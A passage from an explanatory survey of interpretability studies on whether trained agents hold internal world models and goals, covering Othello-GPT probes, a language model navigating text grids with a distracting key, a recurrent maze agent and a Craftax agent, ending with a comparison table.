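The mistake barely lowers the agent's total reward, since six extra steps subtract 0.6 and finishing the level adds 10. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. The test used a single level and activations that the researchers had inserted, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often the agent takes a needlessly long route.

### Othello-GPT

The most famous board-game experiment uses a network trained without any reward. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "A4", without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time,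 compared with 93.29% before training.

At the time, researchers disagreed about whether language models learn anything more than "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between words. Othello-GPT succeeds when it outputs a legal move, whether or not the move is good. Which moves are legal depends on the position on the board, so the network may have learned to track that position. The rival explanation is that it memorised which moves tend to follow which.

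Li and colleagues first ruled out the simplest version of this. They trained another network on data that left out all games beginning with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. The network still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on ordinary test games, many of which began with the missing move.

Nonlinear probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while the same probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. Linear probes never got the error rate below 20%.

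Finally, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They counted every illegal move that the network predicted and every legal move that it left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that can arise in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in 1,000 positions that cannot. The second result is more convincing because the network could not have memorised which moves follow positions that never occur.

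### A simpler code for the board

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white.

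Write "owner" as +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Write "turn" as +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

colour = owner × turn,

where +1 is black and −1 is white. As with the arena network that held F and C × F, a linear probe can't recover this product, even if the network encodes both the owner and the turn perfectly.

Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for colour reached only 75.0%. Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding one of the probe's directions to the activations. These edits left an average of 0.10 errors after changing a disc's owner and 0.02 after removing a disc. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a version of Othello-GPT with one layer.

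### A board model or many local rules?

It is still unclear how general the network's method is. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of both the board and the rules. Other researchers have found many narrow rules inside it. In 2024, Lin and colleagues identified a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it would often be wrong without other neurons to correct it.

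Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree at most four questions deep accounted for over 70% of the variation in activation.

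They then tested whether the network used the neurons as the trees suggested. A square can be a legal move for several reasons, such as a trapped diagonal or a trapped row. The researchers set the neurons for one pattern to zero and compared positions where that pattern made the square legal with positions where a different one did. Outside the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second. The neurons seem to help detect their patterns, but in about two thirds of the first group the square kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must help detect those patterns too.

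Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, probes sometimes detected the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end. If the network always worked out the board first, the board should appear in the earlier layer. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network appears to use both the board and a shortcut.

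Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves, which is also consistent with the networks using a collection of local rules. But local rules are compatible with a board model. Many of the rules in the later layers take the state of the board as input, and the edits show that this input matters. The evidence that the network applies one general version of the rules of Othello is much weaker. Tests in unusual positions could distinguish this from a collection of narrow rules, which is more likely to have gaps there.

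None of this shows what an agent trained by reward would learn. Li and colleagues trained a second version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games by expert players. It is somewhat closer to such an agent because it imitates people who were trying to win. Edits to squares irrelevant to a move's legality often changed its predictions. The researchers suggest that this reflects strategy, but they did not test whether those squares affect who wins or only correlate with experts' choices.

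### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with symbols for the walls, the agent and the goal, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change performance in 300 pairs of grids, so the agent was probably not relying much on cues such as "the goal is usually on the right".

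The researchers then added a key, an object that often accompanies success in games. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% were towards the key. These figures don't show a strong attraction to the key, because only about 3% of the agent's moves were non-optimal and a random step will often happen to be towards the key.

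In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed the key. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. This suggests a bias toward the key, but the researchers do not report how often the agent took the same route in matching grids without a key. The agent reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), a difference that chance could easily explain with about 100 pairs of runs.

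Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions, which explained how keys and doors work, may also have contributed. The agent mostly follows the goal, but the key has some influence, much like the arena agent that mostly followed the coin but sometimes went to the flag.

### What the decoded maps and plans leave open

The researchers also probed the model's activations just before and just after it reasoned about its next move. Each probe received the activations and a cell's coordinates, and predicted what the cell contained. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. The decoded maps were blurry and often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, but the cell rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

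A linear probe reached only 39.1%, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. That inference is doubtful because the linear probe combined its inputs in a way that made the activations change the odds of "goal" against "open space" by the same factor in every cell. The probe could therefore hardly move its predicted goal from one cell to another, even if the activations encoded the goal's position linearly.

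After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, but a decoder's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The decoder predicted the next five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because real routes often repeat the same move, and a decoder could exploit that without detecting a plan.

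Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the grid decoded by the probe, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent was often acting sensibly on a faulty map. But across all moves, the agent's choices fitted the true grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), so some of the errors in the maps probably come from the probe rather than the agent.

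Probes alone also can't show whether the agent uses the map. The grid stays in the text throughout, so the model can reread it, and the map could be a by-product. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried activation patching on 7 × 7 grids, using source scenes in which the agent or the goal had moved. Patching a single layer never changed the action in 456 runs, even at the positions where the probes had worked.

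Patching all the layers at once did change the action, but only at the words that describe the grid or at the last position before the answer. We learn little about the map from either result, because patching every layer at the grid description is close to showing the model a different grid, and patching every layer just before the answer may only copy a finished decision.

These results don't show whether the model uses the decoded map or how the key affects its choice. To study the key's effect, a tester could patch activations from a run on the two-route grid with the key into a run without it, and see whether the agent changes its route.

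### A maze agent that remembers

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent network with 128 memory activations on random 10 × 10 mazes. The network saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, so it had to rely on memory for the rest of the maze. Each time it reached the goal, the researchers returned it to the start without clearing its memory, and its routes became shorter with each attempt. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes.

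The researchers converted each route into a small image and looked for combinations of activations that correlated with combinations of pixels. The ten strongest pairs all had correlations above 0.8, but in randomised networks only the first few pairs were strongly correlated.

Next, they replaced the agent's memory with activations from a run that followed the best route. The agent normally needed about 250 steps to settle on a route, but only about 50 with the new memory. It still needed only about 50 when they kept just the combinations that had correlated with the route and randomised everything else. When they randomised those combinations and kept the rest, it needed about 250 again.

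This is good evidence that the agent uses these activations to find its way. The paper's introduction also reports that disturbing the activations doubled the length of the agent's routes and halved its success, but the detailed results show only the loss of the head start.

It is less clear whether the activations represent a map of the walls or just a remembered series of turns, because the researchers selected them for their correlation with the route. Both would normally lead to the same behaviour. Blocking the remembered route with a new wall would help to distinguish them, since an agent with a map could detour through squares it had already explored, while one with only a series of turns would have to search again.

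### Looking for a goal and not finding one

An attempt to find and change the goals of a small agent had less success than the studies above. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that rewards achievements such as crafting tools and killing monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its next achievement, and the next item it would gather or craft, with high accuracy. But probes on the raw observations did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and possessions usually make the next step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not change what the agent pursued.

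The researcher then trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, for example only for killing cows or only for mining coal. Transplanting the weights that had changed most, between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million, into the original agent was enough to make it do about as well on the new task as the retrained copy. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent usually pursued both.

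The most likely interpretation is that the agent has separate reflexes for different tasks, which small changes to the weights can strengthen, and no general planner that a tester could redirect to a new goal. But the transplants are limited evidence for this, because they show how to give an agent a goal without showing what it was pursuing before. The failed probes are also limited evidence, because the agent might encode its goals nonlinearly or in terms the researcher did not try.

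### The cases compared

The table scores each case on four tests. The strongest evidence from inside a network on the third test still comes from the maze agent that sought both the cheese and the corner, because researchers patched in activations from mazes where only the cheese had moved.

| Network | Readable from activations? | Used? | Separated from a named correlate? | Correct about the effects of interventions? |
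|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Yes, the planned moves | Yes, edits change the route | Not for the targets; for path length, one test found that it follows a correlate | Partly: its weights encode where a push moves a box |
| Othello-GPT | Yes, the state of each square | Yes, edits change the predicted moves | From memorised games, but it has no reward | Yes, for which moves become legal when one square changes |
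| GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds | Roughly, the positions of agent and goal | Unclear: patching one layer had no effect | In behaviour only: it mostly follows the goal, with some influence from the key | Not tested |
| Recurrent maze agent | Yes, features of the route | Yes, replacing them speeds up learning and randomising them removes the benefit | No | Not tested |
| Craftax agent | No better than from the raw observations | Edits to activations had no effect | No | Not tested |
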